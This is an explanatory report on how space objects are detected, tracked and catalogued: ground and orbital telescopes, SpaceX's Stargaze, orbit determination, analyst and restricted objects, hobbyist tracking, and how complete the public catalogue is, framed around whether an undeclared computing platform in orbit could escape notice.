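A satellite's brightness also changes through the night with the angle between the Sun, the satellite and the observer. Ackermann and colleagues modelled a sphere two metres across, with nearly the same cross-sectional area as the small platform's array. Its brightness from the GEODSS sites ranged from about magnitude 13 to 17, a factor of 40, as the Sun's position changed.

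The Earth's shadow is a minor difficulty in GEO but a much bigger one in low orbit. At GEO distance the shadow is about 17 degrees wide, and satellites cross it only in the weeks around the equinoxes, for up to 70 minutes around midnight. A satellite passing overhead at 600 km goes dark once the Sun is about 24 degrees below the observer's horizon, so few satellites in low orbit are visible for most of the night. Rayworth and colleagues found that they were visible mainly in the two hours after sunset and the two before sunrise.

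A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit stays in sunlight above places where the Sun is rising or setting, but its array faces the Sun, so an observer far enough into the night side to have a dark sky mostly sees the unlit back. The radiators would also reflect little sunlight, since an operator would normally keep them edge-on to the Sun so that they stay cool. Telescopes could still detect the satellite from light reflected by the Earth or by its other parts, but the brightness formula is a poor guide here, and radar is more dependable.

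Weather also limits observing time. According to Mostly Missile Defense's *Space Surveillance Sensors* (2012), the sky is clear just over half the time at the GEODSS site in New Mexico, just under half on Maui and less than 40 percent on Diego Garcia. An infrared camera that finds gaps in the cloud has recovered some of the lost time. Wind and humidity can also stop observations, and moonlight makes faint satellites harder to see by brightening the sky behind them.

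### Telescopes on the ground

GEODSS, which dates from 1982, has three sites, each with three telescopes whose mirrors are one metre across. According to Mostly Missile Defense, it makes nearly 80 percent of the American surveillance network's observations of geosynchronous objects (those that orbit once a day). In the early 2000s the Air Force replaced its vacuum-tube cameras with digital ones. In *Deep STARE Technical Advancements and Status*, Faccenda, Ferris and colleagues (2003) expected the new cameras to detect objects as faint as magnitude 17.9, compared with 15.3 before, and gave the field of view as 1.23 by 1.61 degrees (about two square degrees).

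To measure a satellite's position, a GEODSS telescope normally follows the stars. It takes a six-second series of exposures of about 0.3 seconds each, pauses, and then takes a second series. The software combines each series by keeping the brightest value recorded in every pixel, so the stars stay as points and a satellite leaves a streak. The ends of the streak give the satellite's position at two moments, measured against stars with known positions.

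Longer exposures would not help much while the telescope tracks the stars, because a geostationary satellite moves past them at 15 arcseconds per second (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) and crosses one of the camera's pixels in about 0.15 seconds. After that, a longer exposure only lengthens the satellite's streak. The telescope can instead follow the satellite and let the stars streak, which improves the detection limit from magnitude 17.7 to 18.9, according to a pre-upgrade analysis in Mostly Missile Defense. Following most objects requires already knowing their orbits, but a geostationary satellite hardly moves across the local sky, so an operator searching for one can hold the telescope still.

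These limits correspond to quite small objects. Mostly Missile Defense calculates that a matt sphere 36 cm across with a reflectivity of 0.1 would have a magnitude of 17.9 in GEO if the Sun were directly behind the observer. Ackermann and colleagues, who allowed for less favourable angles, found that the smallest sphere GEODSS could detect was usually under 50 cm but sometimes close to 150 cm.

Searching for an unknown platform also takes time. From one site, more than 100 degrees of the geostationary ring are at least 20 degrees above the horizon. A single row of about 62 fields would cover 100 degrees, and one telescope could finish it in about 20 minutes at 20 seconds per field. Satellites in tilted orbits are harder to find because they move north and south of the ring. Allowing for tilts of up to 15 degrees means searching about 3,000 square degrees. At the reported rate of 840 square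 degrees an hour, one GEODSS telescope would take three and a half hours, and all three telescopes together would take a little over one hour.

Searching the geostationary ring for unknown objects seems manageable if someone schedules it. Before GEODSS received new cameras, its telescopes searched for a particular missing object and stopped when they found it. The upgrade added a mode called Step Stare, which completes a whole search pattern and can report uncorrelated tracks, meaning observations that match no known object. Faccenda and colleagues recommended using one telescope in three this way. But Ackermann and colleagues wrote in 2015 that American systems still mostly observed assigned targets. They also noted a wide gap in GEODSS coverage over Western Europe and a narrow one over East Asia. GEODSS could have missed a platform in either gap indefinitely, though other telescopes might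 still have found it.

The network is now getting a second major upgrade, the Ground-Based Optical Sensor System (GBOSS). It doubles the field of view and the search speed and more than triples the sensitivity, according to U.S. Space Force's *Visibility in space magnified*. The upgraded telescopes in New Mexico entered operation in June 2025 and those on Maui in April 2026. Diego Garcia was still waiting in June 2026, according to U.S. Space Force's *The Mighty Watchful Eye* (2026). The Space Force doesn't give a new limiting magnitude. If "triples the sensitivity" means the telescopes can detect objects a third as bright, the limit is now about 1.2 magnitudes fainter, at around 19.

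The Space Surveillance Telescope near Exmouth, in Western Australia, has a much larger mirror, 3.5 metres across, and a field of view of nearly six square degrees. It began as a research prototype in New Mexico. The United States and Australia moved it to Exmouth, where it took its first images in 2020 and began operations in 2022. Ackermann and colleagues put its limit at magnitude 19.5 for objects in GEO and estimated that it could scan the whole visible sky several times a night. They saw a drawback in the new site, which is close to sea level, so the telescope looks through more air than it would from a mountain.

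Smaller telescopes are much cheaper, and a network of them can fill gaps in the large telescopes' coverage. The American companies ExoAnalytic Solutions and Slingshot Aerospace both run worldwide networks of well over a hundred small telescopes and sell the observations. The Russian-led International Scientific Optical Network (ISON) is a useful guide to what such instruments can do. Most of its telescopes have apertures of 50 cm or less, and Ackermann and colleagues give their limit in GEO as magnitude 15 to 16. Many have wide fields of view and can scan the visible part of the ring several times a night. A network with many sites is also more likely to have a clear sky over at least one of them.

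### Telescopes in orbit

A telescope in orbit is above the weather and can work for most of the day. The American Space-Based Space Surveillance satellite (SBSS), launched in 2010, carries a 30 cm telescope in a dawn-dusk orbit at 630 km. The telescope turns on its own mount, which lets it make up to 12,000 observations a day. Canada's Sapphire has to turn the whole satellite to aim its 15 cm telescope and makes about 1,600 observations a day. Sapphire cost $96 million, compared with more than $850 million for SBSS. Both satellites have difficulty observing targets towards the Sun.

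The table compares these instruments with the ground telescopes. The last column shows how much brighter than each limit the small reference platform, at magnitude 13.5, would be if its array were matt and face-on.

| System | Aperture | Field of view | Faintest object in GEO | Small platform's brightness relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEODSS, before GBOSS | 1 m | 2 square degrees | 17.9 | 60 times |
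| Space Surveillance Telescope | 3.5 m | Nearly 6 square degrees | 19.5 | 250 times |
| ISON, typical telescope | 0.5 m or less | Varies, often very wide | 15 to 16 | 4 to 10 times |
| SBSS | 0.3 m | About 2 by 4 degrees (estimate) | 16.5 (estimate) | 16 times |
| Sapphire | 0.15 m | 1.4 by 1.4 degrees | 15 | 4 times |

The margins are 100 times larger for the medium platform and 10,000 times larger for the large one. Judging by the Starlink evidence, a real array can easily be 60 times fainter than the formula suggests. If that were also true in GEO, every system in the table could still easily detect the medium platform. The small one would be at the old GEODSS limit and too faint for the typical small telescope, except when it flashed. Surveys with sensitive telescopes find faint objects near GEO that match nothing in the catalogue, so an object at that brightness could be detected without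 anyone recognizing it as a satellite.

A satellite 1,000 km from a geostationary target receives about 1,300 times as much reflected light as a telescope on the ground. It can also get close to many targets without using much fuel. An orbit 100 km above the geostationary ring takes slightly longer than a day, so a satellite in it drifts about 1.3 degrees west each day relative to those in the ring and passes all of them in about nine months. At any given time, however, it is far from most of them. The opposite side of the ring is 84,000 km away, more than twice as far away as the ground, and Ackermann and colleagues found that a single sensor near GEO could take more than seven days to get another view of a given satellite.

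The United States divides the work near GEO between two programmes, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF & USSF Almanac 2025* (2025). The satellites of the Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP) characterize particular objects in detail. Silent Barker watches wide areas, so it is more likely to discover an undeclared platform. The Space Force developed it with the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that operates American spy satellites. Its first three satellites were launched in September 2023 into orbits above GEO, tilted by 12 degrees, and became operational in early 2025. The tilt takes them above and below the ring, which presumably gives them a better view along it. Their sensitivity is secret and their data go to classified military users, so the public would not necessarily learn of a discovery.

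### Stargaze

The largest optical network in low orbit is Stargaze, which uses the star trackers on SpaceX's Starlink satellites. A star tracker is a small camera that photographs the stars to determine which way a satellite is pointing. Other satellites and debris sometimes cross the picture. A star tracker's software normally ignores them, but SpaceX collects these sightings and uses them to compute orbits.

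SpaceX's *Stargaze* puts the network at nearly 30,000 star trackers, about three per Starlink satellite, which together detect some 30 million passing objects a day. Each camera therefore averages about 1,000 detections a day, or one every minute and a half. McDowell's *Satellite statistics* (2026) listed 34,641 catalogued objects in all orbits in September, which gives an average of nearly 900 sightings a day per object. The sightings must be spread very unevenly. Objects in high orbits probably get few or none, and many of the sightings are presumably of other Starlink satellites, of which 11,114 were active.

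A single sighting gives an object's direction but not its distance. SpaceX knows its satellites' positions accurately, so it can combine several sightings from different places to work out where an object is and how it is moving. Because the cameras are above the clouds and spread around the planet, SpaceX doesn't have to wait for an object to pass over a particular site. Frequent sightings also reveal changes of orbit quickly. SpaceX says Stargaze detected a maneuver in late 2025 that would otherwise have led to a near miss.

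The cameras are not very sensitive. SpaceX has not published their limit, but star trackers typically work with stars down to about magnitude 6 or 7. The formula gives the small platform a magnitude of 5.7 at 1,000 km and 4.2 at 500 km. A Starlink satellite could therefore detect it from several hundred kilometres away if the array faced the right way, and from a shorter distance if it did not. A 10 cm piece of debris would have a magnitude of about 7.3 even at 100 km, and its fast movement would smear the light across many pixels. Starlink's *Stargaze*, the service's technical documentation, states that the system does not track every object in the public radar catalogues, which is consistent with these estimates.

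Distance hardly limits detection of the medium platform. Even if it were 60 times fainter than the formula predicts, it would be about magnitude 5 from 1,000 km. SpaceX plans to put computing satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km, mostly above the Starlink satellites, whose star trackers usually point away from the Earth. An undeclared platform of that size in the same region would probably cross the trackers' pictures many times a day. SpaceX could detect it, but whether anyone else learned of it would depend on what the company shares.

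SpaceX opened the service to other satellite operators on 25 August 2026, McGee (2026) reports in *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators*. The service is free, but operators have to submit their satellites' predicted positions and planned maneuvers. SpaceX compares these with its internal catalogue and warns the operator of any close approaches. The warnings don't cover everything the cameras have detected, so an operator would hear about an undeclared platform from them only if it were on course to pass near one of the operator's satellites.

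Outsiders have had little chance to check the data. In SpaceNews' *Stargazing into the future of SSA*, published in March, Moriba Jah of the University of Texas at Austin asked where the independent assessment was, and worried that Stargaze could become the default just because of its size. Darren McKnight of LeoLabs said that all commercial providers had to show their work. But SpaceX has a strong reason to get the orbits right, since its own satellites depend on them to avoid collisions. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026), SpaceX has agreed to supply the observations to the US military in exchange for access to a military catalogue, so the military evidently sees some value in them.

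## How a detection becomes a catalogue entry

A radar fence or survey telescope usually measures a passing object for a few seconds to a few minutes. Software predicts where every catalogued object should have been at that time and compares the measurements with those predictions to find a match.

Astronomers run the same check on satellites that spoil their images. *Satellite Streaks in HETDEX* (2026), which covers a galaxy survey in Texas, matched 475 of 527 streaks (90 percent) to catalogued objects. At a survey telescope in Chile, about 21 percent of confirmed detections from December 2023 matched nothing, according to *Streak detection in the VST/OmegaCAM archive using deep learning* (2026). Some of these may be satellites whose orbits the United States withholds from the public catalogue used for the comparison, and others may be small debris or matching errors. Uncorrelated tracks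 are common, so an undeclared platform would at first be one among many.

### From a short arc to an orbit

Fixing an orbit takes six numbers, for example three for the object's position at one moment and three for its velocity. A short telescope observation supplies only four: two angles for the object's direction and the rates at which they change. It doesn't supply the distance or its rate of change, so an object twice as far away and moving twice as fast relative to the telescope would leave the same streak.

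Milani, Tommei and colleagues (2010), in *Orbit determination of space objects based on sparse optical data*, tested two ways of getting the missing distance and speed from a later observation, using data from a European Space Agency telescope in the Canary Islands. One method samples the combinations of distance and speed that would keep the object in orbit. The object's energy per kilogram, v²/2 - μ/r, must be negative, or it would escape from the Earth; v is its speed, r its distance from the Earth's centre and μ the Earth's gravitational parameter. The software calculates where each combination would put the object at the time of the later observation and keeps those that fit. This works best when the observations are at most a few orbits apart.

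The other method suits longer gaps. It relies on the object's energy and angular momentum staying nearly constant. Energy is one number and angular momentum is three, so setting them equal at the two times gives four equations for four unknowns, which are the distance and its rate of change at each time. The method fails when one station observes a geostationary satellite at the same hour on different nights, because the geometry hardly changes. A telescope that scanned the geostationary ring on a fixed nightly schedule would have this problem, but its operators could avoid it by varying the schedule.

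Observations of two different objects sometimes fit a single orbit by chance. Milani and colleagues therefore require a third observation that also fits.

A radar measures distance directly, but its angles are much less precise, which leaves the object's sideways speed uncertain. *On the computation of preliminary orbits for space debris with radar observations* (2015) assumes a distance error of only 10 m but still uses two radar tracks to compute a preliminary orbit. *Single track orbit determination analysis for low Earth orbit* (2024) notes that a first estimate of the orbit improves if the measurements come from separate tracks.

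A small error in speed matters because it changes the calculated size of the orbit, and therefore how long each lap takes. The period is T = 2π√(a³/μ), where a is the semi-major axis (the radius, if the orbit is circular). If the estimate of a is wrong by δa, the period is wrong by a fraction 3δa/2a. On each lap, the predicted position slips along the orbit by

Δs = 2πa × 3δa/2a = 3πδa

or about 9.4 km for every kilometre of error in a.

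Suppose the medium reference platform orbits at an altitude of 600 km, and one radar track gives its speed to within 10 m/s, or about 0.13 percent. The semi-major axis is then uncertain by about 18 km, and the error in its predicted position grows by up to 170 km per orbit. Twelve hours later, when the radar passes under the orbit again, the platform could be 1,300 km from its predicted position and arrive almost three minutes early or late.

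A narrow-beam radar might miss the platform, but a radar fence would detect it whenever it arrived, and the software would only have to recognize the new track as the same object. If the new track fixes the platform's position to within 1 km, the error in the semi-major axis drops from 18 km to about 14 m, because any such error shifts the predicted position further with each orbit, and the platform has completed more than seven. The orbit is then accurate enough to predict the platform's position a day ahead to within a few kilometres, unless air drag changes unexpectedly or the platform fires its thrusters. After each later detection, the software refits the orbit to all the measurements.

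*Innovative observing strategy and orbit determination for Low Earth Orbit Space Debris* (2011) simulated a network of telescopes building a catalogue from nothing. After two months, the network had orbits for about 98 percent of the objects large enough for an improved radar to detect. Each orbit needed at least three streaks. Most of the difficulties involved objects whose lowest altitude was under 1,100 km. In some cases the software linked two streaks correctly, but the resulting orbit was too inaccurate to link further streaks.

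The 18th Space Defense Squadron, at Vandenberg in California, maintains the American military catalogue. According to U.S. Space Force's *Navigating the Orbital Racetrack*, combining uncorrelated tracks into a single object takes a lot of manual work and can take a long time. This describes break-ups, in which hundreds of similar fragments travel close together. A lone platform's tracks should be much easier to combine, since few other unexplained tracks would have such a strong echo. In September 2025 the squadron accepted a new system, ATLAS, which it uses to match observations with objects and to schedule sensors. According to Ayre's *ATLAS*, the squadron used the system to process more than 120 launches and catalogue more than 1,883 objects in about six months.

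### Element sets and custody

The Space Force publishes most orbits as element sets. An element set gives the orbit's tilt, orientation and shape, the number of orbits per day, the object's position along the orbit at a stated time, and a number for air drag. Anyone can put these values into a public model called SGP4 to predict where the object will be. SGP4 is fast because it uses averaged values and simple formulas for the Earth's uneven gravity.

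Element sets come without a margin of error. Outsiders estimate it by predicting a satellite's position from an old set and comparing it with the position from a newer set. Buitrago Montenegro (2026), in *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612*, did this for a Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2612, and a commercial radar satellite, ICEYE-X36, leaving out intervals with maneuvers. 95 percent of the errors were no larger than those in the table.

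| Time since the element set | ICEYE-X36 | Cosmos 2612 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.31 km | 0.32 km |
| 1 day | 1.0 km | 0.8 km |
| 3 days | 5.5 km | 2.9 km |
| 7 days | 32 km | 21 km |
| 14 days | 175 km | 120 km |

Starlink satellites are harder to predict, probably because they use their thrusters so often. Jankovic (2026), in *How long can you trust a Starlink TLE?*, found a median error of about 1 km after six hours and 38 km after a week. Jankovic also tried NASA software with a far more detailed model of gravity and drag, but its median error after a week was twice as large, about 76 km. An outsider can't make up for a poor starting orbit with better software. The element set's starting position was already off by around a kilometre, and the detailed model needed the satellite's mass and area, which Jankovic had to estimate.

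The military also keeps more accurate orbits for its own use, which it calculates by numerical integration. A computer moves the object forward in small steps and calculates the pull of the Earth, Moon and Sun, the air drag and the pressure of sunlight at each step. Fitting this model directly to the sensors' measurements avoids the errors that an element set introduces. Commercial tracking gives a rough idea of the difference in accuracy. Jankovic cites a radar service that locates about 95 percent of objects in low orbit to better than 1 km at the time of the estimate, and half of them to better than 200 m. *Constraint-Aware Execution Planning for Hybrid Space-Ground Compute Workloads* (2026) puts SGP4's accuracy in low orbit at 1 to 3 km over a day, which is enough to predict when a satellite will pass but not to assess a possible collision.

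The public orbits are often good enough for maintaining custody of an object. Most of the error is along the object's path, so an error of 150 km after two weeks means the object arrives about 20 seconds early or late. A sensor that watched one point on the path for a minute would probably catch it. An object that doesn't maneuver can therefore go untracked for quite a while and still be easy to find.

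Custody fails sooner if the object maneuvers. It also fails sooner if the object's neighbours are closer than the prediction error, because a new detection could belong to any of them. Custody is also harder to keep in very high orbits. *A dynamical coherency gate for state recovery* (2025) describes a period when NASA's old science satellite OGO-1, whose elongated orbit took it far beyond GEO, was effectively untracked.

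### Conditions for entry

Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps an independent catalogue of space objects, lists the traditional conditions for adding newly found debris to the main American catalogue in *Analyst Objects*:

- The object has stayed in space for more than one full orbit.
- Its orbit is well determined, and trackers have followed it for many orbits.
- They have traced it to a specific launch.

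An object's international designator combines the launch year, the launch's number within that year and one or more letters for the individual piece. U.S. Space Command's *Space-Track.org Demonstration* describes the catalogue as a list of objects of known origin that the command has tracked reliably.

An object that meets the first two conditions but not the third stays an analyst object. An object also stays an analyst object if the squadron tracks it too rarely or keeps confusing it with its neighbours, according to Satcat's *Frequently asked questions*. The squadron gives these objects numbers outside the main sequence. McDowell's *Object Catalogs* (2026) describes how the number ranges differ.

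| Catalogue numbers | Main use | Does a number stay with one object? |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 to 79,999 | Orbits expected after a launch | Often not |
| 80,000 to 89,999 | Analyst objects, traditional range | Often not |
| 270,000 and up | Analyst objects, mostly found by Space Fence | Usually |
| 700 million and up | Analyst objects awaiting a permanent number | Usually not |

Old records can be misleading because analyst numbers are reused. McDowell found numbers whose element sets belonged to several objects in entirely different orbits. Other element sets seemed to be pre-launch estimates with no tracking data behind them.

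In February 2022 the Space Force reported 17,600 analyst objects. McDowell could find good, regularly updated public orbits for slightly under 700 of them, about 4 percent. The total has probably fallen since. It was 16,600 in November 2022, and Secure World Foundation's *Space Situational Awareness* (2024) put the military's full catalogue at more than 45,000 objects in June 2024. The public catalogue listed roughly 30,000 objects in orbit at the time, which suggests about 15,000 analyst objects.

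McDowell has tried to trace the origins of the well-tracked objects. Debris from SNAPSHOT, an American satellite launched in 1965 with a nuclear reactor, has a distinctive orbit and is fairly easy to recognize. Another group comes mostly from three Delta rocket stages that exploded in the 1970s, and McDowell can't tell which fragment belongs to which stage. Sun-synchronous debris often could have come from too many objects for him to identify its source. A platform in a dawn-dusk orbit would be in the same crowded region, but a newly launched satellite is easier to trace than a fragment that trackers first notice decades after its launch.

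The blocks for provisional numbers also caused a shortage of permanent ones. They took up 70,000 to 99,999, so the main catalogue's five-digit numbers ended at 69,999. The Space Force ran out of these on 11 July 2026, when it added a Portuguese satellite called Saramago, according to CelesTrak's *Usage policy*. Saramago became number 100,000. CelesTrak's *Satellite Catalog (SATCAT)* (2026) shows that the catalogue had reached 101,400 by mid-November.

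CelesTrak, which redistributes the catalogue, doesn't offer the new objects in the old two-line element-set format because that format has room for only five digits in the catalogue number. Users who still depend on those files will miss every satellite added since July, as well as SpaceX's first AI1 prototypes if they launch in early 2027.

### Mistaken and missing identities

McDowell points out that a catalogue number belongs to a tracked object, and that its link to a particular satellite is an inference. The Space Force sometimes swaps the numbers of two objects or reassigns a number to a different object. Earlier element sets stay under the original number, so a satellite's record can include part of another satellite's history.

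Shared launches cause many of the delays. One rocket may release dozens of small satellites into nearly the same orbit in quick succession. Trackers can follow each one without knowing which is which, and may have to wait weeks for the owners to contact their satellites and report back. The satellite Saramago went up on a shared SpaceX launch and got its catalogue number only several months later. The US civil tracking system accounts for such delays by assigning a temporary number to any object without a military one, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS SPEC 003 TraCSS Cat Format v2.0.5* (2026).

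Some satellites never get a firm identity. If three identical small satellites fail as soon as they leave the rocket, even their owners can't tell them apart, and the catalogue lists them under names such as "OBJECT C". McDowell assigns the satellites' own names to these entries arbitrarily and marks the matches as uncertain.

Outsiders can also have trouble identifying larger military satellites. Russia launched Cosmos 2612 in April 2026 with five other satellites. In November, Buitrago Montenegro still described the link between that name and its catalogue number as presumed, although the orbit was public and accurate. Outside databases can also give different identities for an observed satellite. *The use of astronomical data for satellite tracking* (2025) compared several sources' identifications for 18 observed tracks and found inconsistencies in seven.

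Some satellites never enter the catalogue. On 3 February 2022, SpaceX released 49 Starlink satellites into a low initial orbit, with a planned low point of 210 km, during a geomagnetic storm that increased air drag. *NORAD Tracking of the February 2022 Starlink Satellites* (Guarnieri, Tsurutani and colleagues, 2023) reports that element sets appeared for only 17 of them, and the other 32 never received an entry. Element sets for six satellites appeared on 5 February, but those satellites were eventually lost. Element sets for the 11 that survived appeared on 8 February.

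Guarnieri and colleagues assume that those 32 fell back to Earth almost at once. The missing entries don't prove this, because a satellite could stay up for a day or more without anyone establishing a lasting orbit for it. Two-thirds of the satellites never appeared in the catalogue, even though the launch was public and the owner wanted to find them. An undeclared platform couldn't hide this way for long, since it would soon have to climb to a higher orbit or burn up.

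A small platform would be easier to hide in a shared launch. It could go unnamed for weeks without attracting attention, and its owner could then give it an ordinary name. Orbital Focus, a website that lists launches, notes that Space-Track sometimes lacks the information to name an object it has already catalogued.

### How sensor time is rationed

Defense Daily reported that the squadron was collecting hundreds of thousands of measurements a day when the catalogue had 44,800 objects. That averages about 4 to 20 measurements per object per day, and a single pass over a radar can produce several of them. The squadron can't give every object the same attention, so it has to set priorities.

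In May 2024 Major General Gregory Gagnon, then the Space Force's head of intelligence, said the service was concentrating on about 1,000 priority targets out of 9,500 satellites, according to Breaking Defense's *Monitoring the heavens*. The targets included adversaries' satellites and some American ones that might be under threat. The Space Force was drawing on 600 sensors, many of them commercial or allied, compared with two or three dozen government sensors in 2019.

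A newly found fragment gets little of this time unless it threatens a satellite. Once its orbit is known well enough for collision warnings, years can pass before anyone identifies its parent object, as is evidently the case for thousands of analyst objects.

A large object of unknown origin would probably get a quick follow-up. Analysts would have reason to ask first whether a known satellite had moved, since satellites maneuver far more often than rockets launch unnoticed. They could check which large satellites had not appeared on schedule and compare their orbital planes with the new object's. Because changing planes takes so much propellant, a satellite that has raised or lowered its orbit usually stays in nearly the same plane for a while. If no satellite was missing, they would look for a recent launch whose path matched the orbit. They might also suspect that a known satellite had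 released the object.

The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* singles out an unidentified object that a Russian satellite released after its launch in June 2025, and mentions repeated close approaches between the two. Russia's involvement and the odd behaviour probably drew more attention than the object's size. Size does matter at re-entry, because Space Command publishes predictions of where and when objects larger than one square metre will come down, but only confirms the re-entry of smaller ones. Even the small reference platform, with its 3.3 square metres of solar array, would probably be large enough for a prediction.

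A platform from an announced commercial launch would raise none of these questions. The squadron would expect a new satellite in that orbit and could catalogue it under the name the owner supplied. Unless the owner was a rival government or the satellite behaved strangely, there would be no obvious reason to include it among the 1,000 priority targets. An owner who wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore do better to register an ordinary satellite than to leave a large object unexplained.

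## How complete the public catalogue is

The public catalogue listed 35,211 objects in Earth orbit on 15 November 2026, according to CelesTrak. Its completeness is the share of all objects in orbit that it lists, but nobody can count them all, and the total depends heavily on the minimum size counted. A completeness figure therefore means little without a stated minimum size, region of space and total number of objects.

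### The choice of denominator

CelesTrak has current orbits for 32,337 of the objects it lists. The table compares that number with several totals from the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026). ESA reports that surveillance networks regularly track about 47,360 objects, and it uses a statistical model called MASTER to estimate how many exist above each size.

| Denominator | Number of objects | Share with a public orbit |
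|---|---|---|
| Listed in the public catalogue | 35,211 | 92% |
| Regularly tracked by surveillance networks | 47,360 | 68% |
| Larger than 10 cm (model) | 68,450 | 47% |
| Larger than 1 cm (model) | About 1.57 million | 2% |
| Larger than 1 mm (model) | About 232 million | 0.014% |

The gap between the first two rows probably consists mostly of analyst objects.

The 47 percent is approximate because ESA's model describes the population in February 2026 and includes about 11,300 active satellites, while CelesTrak listed 17,422 in November. Excluding active satellites from both counts lowers the share to 27 percent. Most of the objects of this size missing from the catalogue are presumably debris not much larger than 10 cm, because smaller fragments are more numerous.

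The catalogue's size cut-off also depends on the orbital region. It is roughly 10 cm in LEO, but *DebrisWatch I* (Blake, Chote and colleagues, 2020) puts it at 50 to 100 cm in GEO. A fragment 30 cm across is therefore probably in the catalogue if it is in LEO, but probably not if it is in GEO.

### Restricted and lost objects

CelesTrak classes each listed object as tracked, restricted or lost. It has a current orbit for each tracked object. The Space Force withholds the orbits of restricted objects. A lost object is probably still in orbit, but nobody has published recent tracking data for it.

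| | Tracked | Restricted | Lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active satellites | 16,890 | 477 | 55 | 17,422 |
| Dead satellites | 2,830 | 66 | 42 | 2,938 |
| Rocket bodies | 2,221 | 64 | 23 | 2,308 |
| Debris | 10,388 | 211 | 1,935 | 12,534 |
| Unknown | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| All objects | 32,337 | 818 | 2,056 | 35,211 |

Debris makes up 94 percent of the lost objects. Fragments are often light for their size, so air drag and the pressure of sunlight can push them off their predicted paths between detections. Some may also have burned up unnoticed. Intact objects are much easier to track. Of the 22,668 satellites and rocket bodies in the table, only 120 are lost, or about one in 190. Of those 120, 55 are active satellites, because the Space Force can lose a satellite, for example after a large maneuver, while its owner stays in contact with it.

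There are 607 restricted satellites and rocket bodies, about five times as many as are lost. If a listed object the size of a computing platform has no public orbit, the most likely reason is that someone decided to withhold the orbit.

McDowell writes in *GCAT*, his catalogue of space objects, that the restricted satellites are US and allied military and intelligence satellites. The public catalogue usually gives a cover name, such as USA 304, and a launch date, but no orbit or re-entry date. Russian and Chinese military satellites generally do have public orbits, as Cosmos 2612 does. An undeclared Chinese platform would probably appear in the catalogue with its orbit, but the Space Force could withhold the orbit of an American one from launch onward.

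Starshield, SpaceX's version of Starlink for the US government, may account for about half of the restricted active satellites. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Starshield Statistics* (2026), another of McDowell's lists, counted 232 Starshield satellites in orbit in June. They make up 49 percent of the 477 restricted active satellites if the Space Force withholds all of their orbits.

### How hobbyists recover withheld orbits

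Anyone with a clear sky can observe a restricted satellite, and hobbyists have been working out the missing orbits since at least the 1990s. *Tracking the Dark Side on a shoe-string budget* (Langbroek, Bassa and Molczan, 2023) describes a group of self-funded observers who follow about 200 objects whose orbits are not public and exchange results on the SeeSat-L mailing list. Some use binoculars and a stopwatch, and others use sensitive video cameras with fast lenses and GPS timing.

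The group often finds a newly launched secret satellite within hours. Observers can usually get the rocket's direction from warnings to ships and aircraft. Together with the launch site and time, this gives the approximate plane of the orbit. An observer works out when that plane will pass overhead in twilight, watches a patch of sky along it and notes when an unfamiliar object passes particular stars. A few of these timed positions, preferably from observers in different places, are enough for a first estimate of the orbit.

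Hobbyists can also track a satellite by its radio signal. According to the Space.com columnist Leonard David, they began doing this for secret satellites in 2006. If a satellite transmits at frequency f and moves away from the listener at speed v, the received frequency changes by -fv/c, where c is the speed of light. For a satellite in low orbit transmitting at 2.2 GHz, the received frequency is about 50 kHz too high when the satellite rises and about 50 kHz too low when it sets. It falls fastest at the closest approach. The same satellite at twice the distance would produce a fall half as steep, so the steepness gives the distance. Measurements from several passes are enough to work out the orbit, and the method works in daylight and through cloud.

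Mike McCants, a member of the group, publishes orbits based on these observations almost every day, and Orbital Focus uses them to fill gaps in its launch lists. McDowell also keeps a separate file of objects that hobbyists, astronomers and foreign networks have observed but nobody has immediately matched to an American entry. He considers most identifications of secret satellites fairly safe.

The hobbyists' count of 200 can't be compared directly with today's 818 restricted objects, because the two counts are three years apart and many of the Starshield satellites were launched after the earlier one. The hobbyists' methods should still work well on a large computing platform. The medium reference platform could be bright enough to see with the naked eye, although it would be harder to see in a dawn-dusk orbit. If it communicated mainly by laser, the radio method might not work at all.

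### What independent telescopes find

Astronomical surveys are a good test of the catalogue because astronomers choose where to point them for reasons unrelated to satellites. A streak in a survey image that matches nothing in the public catalogue may come from a previously undetected object, a restricted, lost or analyst object, or a listed object whose published orbit is too inaccurate for a match.

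*Satellite Streaks in HETDEX* matched 475 of 527 streaks to catalogued objects. Inaccurate orbits probably explain few of the 52 unmatched streaks, apart from those of satellites that had recently maneuvered, because the matching tolerance was wide. An object could match if its predicted path came within a quarter of a degree of the streak, at nearly the same angle. A quarter of a degree is 4.4 km at a distance of 1,000 km. The Earth's rotation carries the telescope sideways by about 0.4 km each second, so a satellite could be ten seconds late, or about 75 km behind its predicted position, and still match. Most catalogued orbits are much more accurate than that, and half of the matches were within 14 arcseconds.

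The objects identified in HETDEX were also fairly bright. Those in GEO had a median magnitude of 13.0, slightly brighter than the small reference platform would be with a matt, face-on array. So 90 percent is a reasonable first guess for the match rate of satellite-sized objects.

Other surveys have found larger unmatched shares. *Streak detection in the VST/OmegaCAM archive using deep learning* reported a share of 21 percent. Many of the unmatched streaks were faint, which suggests small debris. *Automated Detection of Satellite Trails in Ground-Based Observations* (2024) found no match in public catalogues for 19 percent of its detections in images from the MeerLICHT survey telescope. Small debris is a less convincing explanation for these, because many looked much like the catalogued satellites in high orbits. The paper concludes that a large share are satellites, dead satellites or rocket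 stages unknown to the public. Radio telescopes have also picked up unmatched objects, and *Enhanced detection and identification of satellites using an all-sky multi-frequency survey* (2024) reported at least ten passes by such objects.

The highest unmatched share for a mixture of orbits comes from the International Liquid Mirror Telescope in India. Its mirror is a rotating layer of mercury 4 m across, so the telescope can only point straight up. *Serendipitous Detection of Orbital Debris by the International Liquid Mirror Telescope* (Hickson, Ailawadhi and colleagues, 2023) reports 83 streaks in 515 images from ten nights in October and November 2022, about 65 hours of observing. The team matched 43 of the streaks, leaving 40 (48 percent) unmatched. With so few streaks, chance could have moved that share by about 11 percentage points either way.

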